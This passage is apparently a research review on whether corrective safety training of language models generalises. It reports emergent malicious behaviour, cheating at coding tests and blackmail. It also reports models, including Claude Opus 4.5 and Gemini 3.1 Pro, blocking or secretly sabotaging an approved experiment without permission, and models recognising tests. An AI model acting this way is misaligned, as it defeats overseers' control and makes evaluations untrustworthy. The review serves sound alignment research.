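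Some of the benefit of training with explanations may have nothing to do with their content. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model to put the answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But a neutral sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set also raised the share to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this.

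Their experiment used a stated policy, while Kutasov and colleagues used ethical reasoning, so it doesn't show that the same thing happened with Claude. But it suggests a useful control for such studies, which is to train on responses with equally long but irrelevant explanations.

### A few examples with wide effects

An image classifier in the CIFAR-10 experiments usually starts from random weights and trains only on 50,000 images. A language model has already been trained on a wide range of text, so a few examples can strengthen a general tendency it already has. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases.

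Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started with a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It had begun giving malicious answers in unrelated conversations, for instance when users asked for ways to make money. After they trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its responses to a set of test questions were malicious. When they instead used a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the figure fell to 0.5%.

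This works in both directions because the bad and good examples seem to act on something the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that is strongest for text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the insecure-code model behave better. Training on either kind of good example may have weakened the same general pattern.

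But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code, even though it had lost most of its wider malicious behavior. A correction can therefore change a general tendency without fully fixing the particular failure that produced it. The malicious behavior had also come from a short, recent period of training, which may make it unusually easy to reverse.

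Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found wide effects in a more ordinary training run at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of the usual data with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. On 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, the new model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. On one test that tempts models to cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

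Jagadeesh and colleagues chose the traits in advance rather than collecting failures, so their result is more evidence about how far good training can spread than about repairing a known fault. As a control, they rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits on conversations from many subjects, and none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly. This suggests that the reward, and not just the choice of conversations, produced the effect.

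### Evidence of memorization

A correction may fail on new cases for reasons other than memorization. The model may never have learned the correction even for its training cases, or the new cases may be harder. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report a drop from 22% to 15%, but not how often the trained model still chose harm in the scenarios it trained on, so their figures can't show whether it memorized them.

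Evidence of memorization requires comparing trained cases with similar untrained ones. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, come close to this. They trained a small Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 on office tasks, such as creating customer records in a simulated web browser. In one version, GPT-5.2 followed safety rules, which required it to warn the user about an invalid email address, for example. In the other, it ignored safety. The table shows the Llama model's imitation error, which measures how far its actions differed from GPT-5.2's:

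| Behaviour imitated | Tasks seen in training | New tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 | 9.4 |
| Without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 | 1.1 |

The model learned both kinds of behaviour about equally well on the training tasks, so it had not simply failed to learn the safe one. Error without safety rules hardly rose on the new tasks, so they weren't much harder in general. Safe behaviour depended much more on having seen the task than behaviour without safety rules did.

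We would expect this if the model had memorized how to act safely in each task. Slutzky and colleagues suggest that it could also happen because safe behaviour varies more from task to task, so a model needs more tasks to learn the general rule. They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. The two explanations are compatible, since a model with too few tasks to learn the rule may memorize instead, as image classifiers seem to do with rare pictures. Training on more tasks with the same total number of examples would show whether the gap closes.

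The Gemini results show less sign of memorization, since attack success fell by the same average amount on tools used in training and tools left out of it. Guo and colleagues likewise found that robustness rose against both training attacks and held-out ones. Both training sets contained many different attacks, which makes memorizing each one less useful.

### When a model may recognize the test

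Unlike an image classifier, a language model can sometimes detect that a scenario is artificial, and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Training on scenarios that resemble a test could teach it to behave well only in that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues give this as a reason not to train on a test, because a good score would then no longer reveal the underlying problem. They used models that finished pretraining before the blackmail scenario became public. This rules out familiarity with that test, but the models could still have recognized the scenario as artificial.

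Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by including 16 tests based on real conversations with users. A model trained on the chosen traits across many subjects did better than the comparison model on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points, so some of the improvement carried over to realistic inputs. The average gain over all 53 tests was 9.1 points. The smaller gain on the tests based on real conversations could mean that the model behaved better when a test looked artificial, or that real conversations left less room for improvement.

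Researchers can also look for new failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, after Anthropic had largely eliminated blackmail in its tests. In one new scenario, an agent working at an AI company objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the earlier tests of harmful behaviour, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs.

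Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that the scenario might be a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspecting a test did not obviously make it behave better. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced failures, and they adjusted this one using Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, so the rates can't be used to rank the models.

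These failures show that eliminating blackmail did not make the models reliable in every new situation. The correction may still have improved behavior beyond blackmail, because older models might have done even worse. Running the same scenarios on Claude models from before and after the new safety training would help to test this.
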